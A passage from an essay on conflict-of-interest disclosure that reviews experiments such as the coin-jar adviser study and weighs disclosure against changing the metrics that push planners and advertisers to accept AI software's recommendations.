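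Later studies mostly had similar results. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns and colleagues (2018) let people donate to climate protection, with a large amount suggested as the default. The default raised donations, and explaining its purpose did not noticeably weaken the effect. In *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016) also found that disclosure left the effect of defaults largely intact. Asking people to spell out their own preferences reduced it more. This suggests having the planner enter an estimate before the screen shows the forty crates.

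These experiments tested defaults, which people may follow without thinking. Disclosure helps even less when a planner deliberately protects a percentage to keep a bonus, because there is no mistake to correct.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in jars, which they saw briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had looked more closely gave each student a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the student's estimate was accurate, others when it was high.

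| Adviser's pay | Average suggestion | Average final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| For high estimates, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| For high estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Students who knew about the conflict marked the advice down by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by about $4, so the students' estimates were slightly higher than they would have been without the disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the discount they expected, and partly because they felt the warning made it fair to exaggerate.

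*The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to follow the advice, because refusing would seem to accuse the adviser of dishonesty. The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. An advertiser might feel this pressure from a Google sales representative on the phone, but is unlikely to feel it from a dashboard.

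Some studies have found no harm from disclosure, including *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013). *Patient Responses to Physician Disclosures of Industry Conflicts of Interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021), a field experiment, found that notices about doctors' payments from industry left patients better informed but did not change how much they trusted the doctors.

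Disclosure may change the people who have to make it more than the people who receive it. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose the conflict turned it down more often, and then gave better advice. Unlike the advisers in the jar experiment, a software company can change how it is paid, and it might prefer to do so if it had to print "we earn more when you accept" beside each suggestion.

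### Disclosure compared with a different metric

The worked example of the acceptance threshold shows why the content of a disclosure matters. In it, the planner is right 90% of the time, the software is right 75% of the time, and the score loss is 0.30. The two estimates below 75% are guesses about how a planner might react to learning that the vendor profits from acceptance.

| What happens | Planner's estimate of the AI's accuracy | Acceptance threshold | What the planner does |
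|---|---|---|---|
| Planner does not know that overrides lower the score | 75% | 0.85 | Overrides |
| Employer discloses this | 75% | 0.70 | Follows the AI |
| Employer also discloses the vendor's gain, and the planner reacts mildly | 72% | 0.70 | Follows the AI |
| Same disclosure, and the planner reacts strongly | 65% | 0.70 | Overrides |
| Employer removes the penalty | 75% | 0.85 | Overrides |

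Explaining that overrides lower the score can make over-reliance worse, because the planner learns of a penalty they had been ignoring. Someone who had feared a much larger penalty, as the Haifa parents may have, becomes more willing to override instead. Disclosing the vendor's gain helps only if the planner lowers their trust in the software by roughly the right amount. If the software were right 95% of the time, a planner who reacted strongly to the disclosure would override the software and do worse.

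In this example, removing the penalty works without the planner having to guess anyone's motives. Google made this kind of change when it let agencies count dismissed recommendations towards the 70% requirement. If Google had only published a notice explaining the stricter rule, the bicycle shop's agency would still have had to choose between protecting its client's money and keeping its own badge.

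Changing a metric also has drawbacks. An employer that stops tracking how often planners accept the AI's suggestions may not notice a planner who rejects good ones out of habit, like the merchants who kept slow-selling car parts on the shelves. The employer could score outcomes instead, but the result of a single order depends heavily on luck, and someone still has to choose which outcomes to measure. Regulators would find it hard to design scores for every industry, which is one reason lawmakers often require only disclosure.

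The off switch in the Digital Fairness Act falls between the two approaches. People who used it would no longer face a score loss, and others could keep a display they enjoy. But a driver with 5,000 miles on the counter may be the least willing to turn the display off, and an employee usually cannot switch off a number that a manager also sees.

Disclosure is more useful when it reaches someone who can act on it. Studies of disclosure to advisees have mostly tested people who had to decide on the spot. A regulator, a union or a court has more time and can compare many cases. naviHealth's case managers knew about the 1% target and were still under pressure to meet it. But a lawyer with the records that Judge Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce can check how managers enforced the target.
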